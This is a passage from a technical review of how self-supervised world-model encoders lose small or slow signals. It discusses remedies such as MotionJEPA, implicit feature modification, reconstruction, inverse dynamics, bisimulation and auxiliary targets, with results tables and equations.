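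The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because each higher level also receives its input from the level below. The method had little effect in environments where the fastest and slowest variables changed at similar rates. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels lost the pose of the legs, which suits route planning but not the study of how the robot walks.

### Predicting what changed between frames

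MotionJEPA, the method Karmann and colleagues propose, keeps the usual regulariser and adds a separate reward for encoding change. Let $x_t$ be a frame and $z_t = f(x_t)$ its representation. Training computes the extra terms in three steps:

1. It subtracts each frame from the next. A static background cancels, except where a moving object covers or uncovers it.
2. A second encoder, $e$, turns this difference image into a vector, $d_t = e(x_{t+1} - x_t)$.
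3. A small network, $q$, estimates $d_t$ from the representations of the two original frames.

With $\hat z_{t+1}$ as the ordinary prediction of the next representation, the full loss is

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert q(z_t, z_{t+1}) - d_t \rVert^2 + 0.25\,\text{SIGReg}(z) + 2\,\text{SIGReg}(d)$$

The last term keeps the second encoder from outputting a constant, which would make the difference trivial to predict. The vectors $d_t$ must therefore vary, and $q$ can predict that variation only if $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ contain information about what changed. The SIGReg term on $z$ still allows the main encoder to keep static features. The ordinary predictor in these experiments receives the agent's actions, but the new terms do not use them. Engineers can discard $e$ and $q$ after training.

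With the same weights in every game, the average probe error was 0.004 in Pong, 0.021 in Dino and 0.061 in Golf. The error for Golf's static wood background was only 0.033, so the encoder did not lose the background by encoding the moving objects.

Karmann and colleagues then tested planning in four simulated tasks from the LeWorldModel study. They replaced the plain backgrounds with a wood texture, using a different crop for each run and keeping it fixed during the run. The planner compared 300 candidate action sequences at a time, and each plan covered 25 simulation steps. In the 50-step test, it planned again halfway through. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

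| Method | Cube | Push-T | Reacher | Two rooms | Mean, 25 steps | Mean, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 43.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.8 | 20.4 | 11.8 |
| LeWorldModel, pooled frames | 55.2 | 14.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 41.7 | 31.9 |
| MotionJEPA without SIGReg on $z$ | 60.4 | 76.8 | 24.8 | 99.6 | 65.4 | 49.2 |
| MotionJEPA | 78.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 99.6 | 81.8 | 70.3 |

MotionJEPA raised mean success over 25 steps from LeWorldModel's 20.4% to 81.8%. The gain seems to come from a better representation, since a two-layer probe's average error for the agent's position in Push-T fell from 121 to 8.6 simulation units. Part of the gap may come from tuning, because LeWorldModel used its default SIGReg weight. In Pong, tuning that weight had cut LeWorldModel's average error by a factor of ten.

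Without SIGReg on $z$, the encoder receives little reward for static features. This version's largest drop was in Reacher, where a two-jointed robot arm has to move to a given position. In the complete MotionJEPA, the probe could read the position of Reacher's target about as well as in LeWorldModel. Karmann and colleagues argue that static content can be useful because it may show goals or obstacles, and the drop in Reacher is consistent with that. But they did not report probe results for the reduced version, so the loss of static information is not the only possible explanation.

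MotionJEPA relies on important changes being visible between neighbouring frames, which can fail for a slow, faint signal. Suppose that a signal has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 between successive frames, and that each frame adds fresh noise of variance 0.01. In a single frame, the signal has 100 times the variance of the noise. Subtracting one frame from the next leaves a signal variance of $2(1 - 0.99) = 0.02$, equal to the noise variance in the difference image. Subtracting frames 50 steps apart would raise the ratio to about 40, but choosing that gap requires knowing roughly how fast the signal changes.

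The second encoder could also suppress features, because it determines which changes $d_t$ records. One large, predictable movement might fill $d_t$ and leave no room for a smaller one. This did not happen in the three games, but no theorem rules it out.

### Harder comparisons between still images

For still images, Robinson and colleagues had already proposed implicit feature modification in 2021 to stop contrastive encoders from relying on one easy feature. It makes matching harder by changing the representations instead of the images. During training, it moves the positive a distance $\varepsilon$ away from the image it should match and every negative the same distance towards that image, the directions that raise the loss fastest. If the encoder relies on colour, this weakens the evidence from colour, so using shape as well can reduce the loss further.

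If $v$ is the representation of the image, $v_+$ that of the positive and $v_i$ those of the negatives, the modified loss simplifies to

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\left(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i \exp\frac{v^\top v_i - v^\top v_+}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Robinson and colleagues average this with the ordinary loss, which is the same formula with $\varepsilon = 0$. On their artificial images, the method improved linear readouts of colour, texture and shape together at all three temperatures they tried. Changing the temperature alone had improved some features only by worsening others. On lung scans, the share of variance that a linear readout explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

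The modification is equivalent to counting each negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, or about 1.5 times for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.5$. It does not add a negative that shares the easy feature. This suggests that if random bits or digits already separate every negative clearly from the positive, the modification does little to make the encoder learn anything else.

A later comparison in *Learning the Unlearned* is consistent with this. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained encoders on images that combined a CIFAR-10 photograph with an unrelated MNIST digit in a fourth channel. Linear probes identified the photographed object with 29% accuracy after ordinary SimCLR training and 11% after implicit feature modification, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The probes identified the digit almost perfectly in both cases.

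Zhang, Lan and colleagues instead propose training in stages. The first stage trains an ordinary encoder, then clusters the images by their representations. The next encoder draws its negatives only from the same cluster as the image being matched. If the first encoder grouped images by digit, the negatives now mostly show the same digit, so the second encoder has to use other features to tell the images apart. Later stages repeat the process, using only negatives that shared a cluster with the image at every earlier stage. The final representation joins the outputs of all the encoders. After three stages with five clusters each, accuracy was 87% for the objects and 99% for the digits.

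The staged method resembles within-recording negatives, except that it has to discover which images share a nuisance instead of getting that grouping from the recording. Results for individual stages support the explanation. With only two clusters per stage, the digits dominated until the fifth stage, when the encoder suddenly switched to the objects and became worse at digits. Joining the outputs of the stages preserved information about both digits and objects.

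The number of images limits how many clusters and stages the method can use, because $K$ clusters and $N$ stages can produce $K^N$ groups, and each needs enough images to fill a batch. The method also assumes that clustering separates the dominant feature from the signal. If nearly all water birds appear against water, a cluster of water scenes will contain few land birds. Distinguishing the two kinds of bird then does little to reduce the next encoder's loss, although the encoder may learn finer differences among water birds.

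Joining the outputs can also make a feature harder to use. The same study applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and evaluated it with a test that compares representations directly instead of training probes. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on questions about an object's orientation fell from 26.7% to 6.7%.

### Combining reconstruction with other losses

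Another approach is to require the encoder to retain enough information to redraw its input. In 2023, Li, Fan and colleagues, in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, combined the contrastive loss with inpainting, in which a decoder fills in hidden patches of an image:

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 10\,L_{\text{inpainting}}$$

Training used inpainting alone first and then both losses. On images of a digit over a photographed object, linear readouts of four contrastive methods identified the digit with 15–16% accuracy. The combined loss raised this to 88.3%, while accuracy for the background object was 46.5%, compared with 49.0% for the best contrastive method. Doubling SimCLR's representation from 512 to 1,024 numbers had no effect on digit accuracy by itself.

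These scores apply to frozen encoders. When Li and colleagues continued training the whole encoder on labels, SimCLR reached 92.4% on digits and the combined method 93.3%, so with enough labels, later training could largely recover what pretraining had missed. On ImageNet, the combined loss gave no benefit with the usual alterations. When random cropping was the only alteration, it reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for MoCo, a contrastive method. Reconstruction seems to help most when the alterations do not remove the easy feature.

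Linear readouts of the combined method also identified age and gender in face photographs better than those of the contrastive methods. The method still has no mechanism for separating useful detail from useless detail, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may preserve information that later tasks do not need.

The same combination could help latent prediction. In the earlier two-channel example, the nuisance $n$ had a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.99 between steps, and the signal $s$ had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Suppose that the code has two numbers and the first already carries $n$. Latent prediction prefers to fill the second with a quadratic function of $n$, whose loss is 0.04, instead of $s$, whose loss is 0.19. A decoder gains nothing from that function because it already has $n$, but adding $s$ reduces its squared error by 1. If reconstruction has weight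 $w$, the encoder keeps $s$ when

$$w > 0.19 - 0.04 = 0.15$$

If the signal's variance were 0.01, the weight would have to exceed 15. Reconstruction can therefore make an encoder record something new instead of another function of the nuisance, but recording a small modulation reduces the reconstruction loss only slightly. If the code can hold only one number, adding reconstruction cannot help, because both losses are lower when that number encodes $n$.

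In *Small Features Matter*, Ikram, Christ and colleagues (2025) combine the losses for the opposite reason. They start from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment partly by reconstructing images, and argue that reconstruction can emphasise irrelevant features over small but important ones. They add a loss for predicting future representations and report better performance on Atari games and on control tasks with visual distractions. In the linear model, the added loss should help when the large nuisance is hard to predict, but not when it is a constant background, which both losses favour encoding. DreamerV3 also learns from rewards, so the results do not isolate what the two unsupervised losses achieve together.

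*Learning Robust Representations for World Models without Reward Signals* (2025) examines how reconstruction, contrastive learning and inverse dynamics capture different parts of an observation, including background, noise and slowly changing factors, and combines them into one objective. Combining losses helps only when one preserves what the others omit, so the combined objective can still leave out a signal that is small, unpredictable and unnecessary for distinguishing observations.

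Reconstruction is not always necessary. *Dreamer-CDP* replaces it with a JEPA-style predictor and matches the original Dreamer agent in Crafter, a survival game where earlier methods without reconstruction did worse. Dreamer agents also receive rewards, which may have helped preserve features that latent prediction alone would have lost.

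## Interventions that add actions, rewards or labels

Researchers can add outside information to training instead of assuming what matters. This information can be the actions an agent took, the rewards it received, or labels for the quantity they want to keep.

### Recovering the action from two frames

Inverse dynamics trains a small network, $h$, to work out which action $a_t$ the agent took from the representations just before and after it. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, add this to latent prediction and use no other safeguard against collapse:

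$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

A constant encoder would give $h$ the same input every time, so $h$ could do no better than output the average action, which would leave an error equal to the variance of the actions. To lower that error, the encoder has to record something that the action changed.

Encoding a constant background does not help recover the action, because the background looks the same whatever the agent does. It does not raise the prediction error either, and the loss has no SIGReg or VICReg term to reward it, so the loss is the same whether or not the background is encoded. Encoding an object that moves at random increases the loss, because it makes the next representation harder to predict without helping to recover the action.

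Inverse dynamics located the moving dot well under every type and strength of noise in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. With three dots, its probe error was 0.035 for the dot that the agent moved, 0.298 for the random dot and 0.272 for the stationary dot. The last two errors are slightly worse than those of an untrained encoder. In contrast, the JEPA with VICReg kept only the stationary dot.

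Ivashkov and colleagues tested the same tendency by changing what the agent could control. Their encoder output 64 numbers, but almost all the variance lay in two directions when the agent moved one dot, and in four when it moved two dots independently. When they added a dot that moved on its own to the one-dot setup, almost all the variance still lay in two directions. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not turn it. A decoder trained on the frozen representations produced a blurred average of the triangle's orientations.

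The same tendency removes relevant things that the agent does not control, such as traffic lights and other cars when the agent is driving. The inverse-dynamics model that lost the ball in Pong was a Sensorimotor World Model. Karmann and colleagues searched for the best weight $\lambda$, but this only reduced the average error in Pong from 0.657 to 0.651. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method can discard information unrelated to the training actions, which they consider "a feature rather than a bug".

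Indirect control is an intermediate case. In Push-T, the agent can move the block only by pushing it. A two-layer probe explained 88% of the variance in the block's orientation after training with inverse dynamics, compared with 99% after training with SIGReg. In planning, inverse dynamics still roughly matched SIGReg on Push-T and two other tasks, and it succeeded 84% of the time on a task with a robot arm and a cube, compared with 59% for SIGReg. These scenes lacked the wood-textured backgrounds on which LeWorldModel's planning had largely failed.

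What an encoder learns from inverse dynamics also depends on the agent's behavior in the training data. Pendharkar trained an encoder this way on images containing the unpredictable bit. When the agent acted randomly, a probe recovered the bit with 52% accuracy. When the agent usually took the rewarded action, which matched the bit, accuracy was 100%. The bit helped to identify the action in that case, so the demonstrations worked as labels. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that an encoder can learn a nuisance variable for the same reason if it happens to correlate with the agent's choices.

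### Longer sequences and moving distractors

An encoder can retain enough information to recover each individual action and still lose some of what the agent controls. Suppose a lift moves up or down one floor at a time, and the encoder records only the remainder when the floor number is divided by 3. This is enough to identify every move and predict the next remainder, but floors 1 and 4 get the same representation. Comparing frames three moves apart reveals the problem, because three moves up and three moves down leave the same remainder.

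Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, use longer sequences for a related reason. They study unstable systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart, where a small tilt grows unless a controller corrects it. They prove that the prediction loss with SIGReg can reach its minimum even when the encoder drops every unstable direction. In their linear construction, the stable variables are Gaussian and evolve independently of the unstable ones, so an encoder can reach the minimum by copying only the stable variables, much as another encoder did by copying fixed noise.

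Their remedy is to recover a whole sequence of $H$ actions from the first and last representations. If the encoder dropped a direction that the actions can reach, two different sequences would lead to the same final representation, and no network could recover which one was taken. In a linear system with sufficiently varied actions, exact recovery therefore guarantees that the encoder keeps every direction reachable in $H$ steps. Exact recovery also requires a representation with at least as many numbers as the action sequence, so in practice the loss only encourages the encoder to keep these directions.

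On the simulated cart and pole, a controller derived from a linear approximation of the learned model succeeded in none of ten trials with SIGReg and in all ten with the new loss. But planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in 90–100% of trials even with SIGReg. The SIGReg encoders had therefore kept enough information to balance the pole, and the linear controller failed because the learned model was inaccurate near the upright position. The experiment shows a benefit of recovering actions, but not the complete loss of information that the theorem allows.

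Moving distractors are a further problem. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits the representation into two parts. The first has 128 dimensions, receives the actions and is trained by inverse dynamics. The second has 64 dimensions and does not receive the actions, and training penalises it for containing information about them. Training also uses SIGReg, and the planner uses only the first part. The table gives success rates on four simulated tasks with and without two coloured rectangles as distractors.

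| Task | LeWorldModel, none | Inverse dynamics, none | Split code, none | LeWorldModel, two | Inverse dynamics, two | Split code, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Two rooms | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Small differences mean little, since distractors are very unlikely to have made Push-T easier, and the figures for the two older methods without distractors come from other papers. The larger differences suggest that inverse dynamics protects against a few distractors in most tasks. With more distractors, its success rate fell to 0.27 on Push-T and 0.46 in the two rooms, while the split code still achieved 0.57 and 0.82. However, the split code's planner cannot use anything the agent does not control, even if the second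 part of the code records it.

### Why video without actions can be harder

Much of the available video has no record of actions. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an encoder trained on such video can support an agent that later learns from rewards. The answer depends on the noise. If it is new in every frame, both predicting future frames and contrastive learning can recover the agent's state from a manageable amount of video. This assumes that the video covers the possible states and that different states lead to distinguishable futures.

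*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) uses "exogenous noise" for anything that changes by its own rules, is unaffected by the agent and does not affect the task, such as ducks moving on a pond. This noise can be correlated over time.

Misra and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a screen of identical mazes, only one of which the agent controls. Suppose there are nine mazes with ten positions each. A learner given only video cannot identify the agent's maze, so it has to distinguish all $10^9$ combinations of positions. If it is also given the actions, it can find the right maze and track only that maze's ten positions.

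Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose an encoder assigns each frame to one of $L$ states, and later learning uses only those states. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, if

$$L \le 2^{\frac{1}{4\varepsilon} - 1}$$

then there is an environment where the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible by more than $\varepsilon$. More video or more practice doesn't help. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is $2^{24}$, or about 17 million states. With action labels, an agent could learn the same environment from an amount of data that grows only polynomially.

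The theorem is a worst-case result about compact, frozen codes with discrete states. It does not mean that a continuous representation must lose the signal, because a vector of nine numbers could record the position in every maze. Misra and colleagues expect video to suffice in some easier cases, such as when the agent's own state is the best predictor of the next frames.

Their experiments followed the same pattern. They added ten coloured diamonds, moving along fixed paths, to a grid world and a shooting game. Agents using contrastive representations failed completely. Those using representations trained to predict future frames did better, but their performance fell as the diamonds grew. A method that infers actions from frames several steps apart still worked well. When the diamonds in the grid world were instead drawn afresh at every step, predicting future frames also worked.

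Efroni and colleagues had already shown how to avoid the problem using action data. Their algorithm sends an agent along known sequences of actions and trains a classifier to identify the sequence from the final frame. If the classifier cannot distinguish two sequences, the algorithm treats them as leading to the same state. The amount of data it needs grows polynomially with the number of states the agent can influence and does not depend directly on the number of background states. This guarantee requires the agent's actions to have nearly deterministic effects.

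### Rewards and bisimulation

Adding actions to latent prediction did not recover Pendharkar's bit when the agent acted at random, but adding rewards did. Rewards raised the probe's accuracy from 0.51 to 1.00 in the main environment and the grid world. This worked when the bit determined the reward, whether or not the agent controlled the bit. When the bit had no effect on the reward, accuracy stayed at about 0.51.

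The remedy also worked when only some of the 20,000 training transitions had rewards attached:

| Share with a reward label | Number of labels | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.72 |
| 2% | 400 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Two percent was the smallest share that passed Pendharkar's threshold of 0.75 for counting the bit as kept. This case is unusually easy because the reward depends only on whether the action matches the bit, so each labelled transition reveals the bit's value exactly. A reward that arrived late or depended on many features would provide much less information about any one of them.

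Bisimulation, which treats states as equivalent when their rewards and futures match, gives a general account of what a reward adds. A graded version measures the distance between two states as

$$d(s, s') = \max_a \Big[\,|r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_a(s, s')\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $W_a$ is the distance between the distributions of next states, itself measured using $d$.

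Two of Pendharkar's images that differ only in the background are at distance 0, because the background never affects a reward. Two that differ in the bit give opposite rewards for every action. If the bit keeps its value with probability $p \ge 0.5$, their distance works out as

$$d = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(2p - 1)}$$

The distance is 1 at $p = 0.5$, as Pendharkar also calculated, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it rises to 10 when the bit never changes. It is therefore at least 1, however unpredictable the bit is. At $p = 0.5$, bisimulation keeps the bit and merges the backgrounds, while latent prediction favours the background over the bit.

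Bisimulation depends on rewards that vary. If every state the agent has visited gave the same reward, they all count as equivalent and an encoder could merge them. Efroni and colleagues point out that such an encoder does not help the agent explore until it finds its first informative reward.

### Auxiliary targets

The reward can be replaced by any quantity computed from the observation. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a JEPA has an extra network that predicts such a quantity, $p(o)$, from the representation of an observation $o$. Two observations are equivalent if $p$ has the same value for both, now and after any sequence of actions applied to both. The paper proves that if the world is deterministic and both the JEPA's prediction loss and the extra network's loss are exactly zero, observations that are not equivalent must have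 different representations.

The proof starts with two observations that have the same representation. The extra network gives them the same output, so their current values of $p$ must match. For any action, the predictor gives them the same next representation, so their next values must match too. Repeating the argument shows that their values match after every sequence of actions, so the two observations must be equivalent.

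Training on a simple target can therefore preserve much more information than the target itself contains. Yu and colleagues trained a model on both reward and prediction, using pictures of zero to eight objects where each action added or removed one. The reward was 1 for four objects and 0 otherwise, but the representations formed nine clusters, one for each count. Three and five objects earn the same reward, but adding an object earns a reward only from three, so the representation has to distinguish them to predict what follows. Training the encoder on reward alone separated the counts only roughly, and training it on prediction alone collapsed everything into one cluster.

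The objects' colour and shape stayed fixed within each episode, much like a constant background, yet a decoder could not recover them from the nine-cluster representation. It probably helped that the model had no SIGReg or VICReg term to reward differences between episodes. The theorem does not guarantee this result, since it allows an encoder to keep irrelevant details. Yu and colleagues showed the clusters when they were most compact during training, judged using the true counts, and sometimes saw them spread out later. When they used a random 256-number function of the image as the target instead, the decoder recovered the objects' positions and some of their colour and shape.

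Zhu and colleagues added a training target chosen for the task in their bouncing-ball world, where LeWorldModel's representation had not reflected the red ball's position. A small network had to predict every ball's position and size from the representation. They removed this network after training, so it added no computation during planning.

Some of their worlds contain several identical balls, which have no natural order. The target is therefore a sum over the balls. If $b_i$ contains the position and size of ball $i$, and $W$ is a fixed matrix of frequencies, the target is

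$$y = \sum_i \big[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\big]$$

The sum over the balls is the same in any order. Adding their positions directly would be too, but balls at 1 and 3 would give the same total as two balls at 2. Sums of the cosines and sines of the positions at several frequencies usually differ between such arrangements.

With one white ball, the planner's success rate at bringing the red ball to a target four steps away rose from 1.1% to 92.4%. With six white balls, it rose from 1.9% to 67.2%. The correlation between distances in the representation and distances the red ball moved rose from about zero to 0.43, while the correlation for the single white ball fell from 0.42 to 0.33. Success required only that the red ball end within one pixel of its target, so these results do not show whether the planner avoided the white balls.

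The gains were much smaller, between 2 and 5 percentage points, on four standard tasks where LeWorldModel already worked. We would expect this if the extra target mainly restores missing information. The simulator supplied the positions without error. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an object detector could supply them for real video, but they did not test one.

### The cost of choosing the signal in advance

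Engineers use self-supervised learning partly because one encoder can serve tasks that nobody has specified yet, and each of these remedies gives up some of that generality. Actions require the designer to specify the least, since training on them favours whatever the agent controls, but most medical scans and many films come with no actions. A reward ties the encoder more closely to a particular task. Pendharkar's reward-trained encoder dropped the bit whenever it was irrelevant to the reward, so a later task that needed the bit would require a new encoder.

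Labels can be even more specific. The physicist with the pendulum films could measure the angle in a few hundred frames and train the encoder to predict it. But the physicist could also use those measurements to train a network without self-supervision. Adding self-supervision is worthwhile only if the unlabelled films improve the result or the encoder also keeps other useful features. The counting experiment is encouraging here, because combining prediction with a two-valued reward separated the counts better than the reward alone did.

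Pendharkar's results with 400 labels suggest that a small number could be enough, but those labels came from 12-by-12 images with one missing bit. The counting and bouncing-ball images were 64 by 64 pixels, and the planning tests all took place in simulators. Pendharkar proposes testing the idea at a larger scale by freezing a large pretrained encoder and adding a small network trained on a few rewards. That would work only if the encoder's output still contained some trace of the signal, because a network that receives only that output cannot recover information missing from it.
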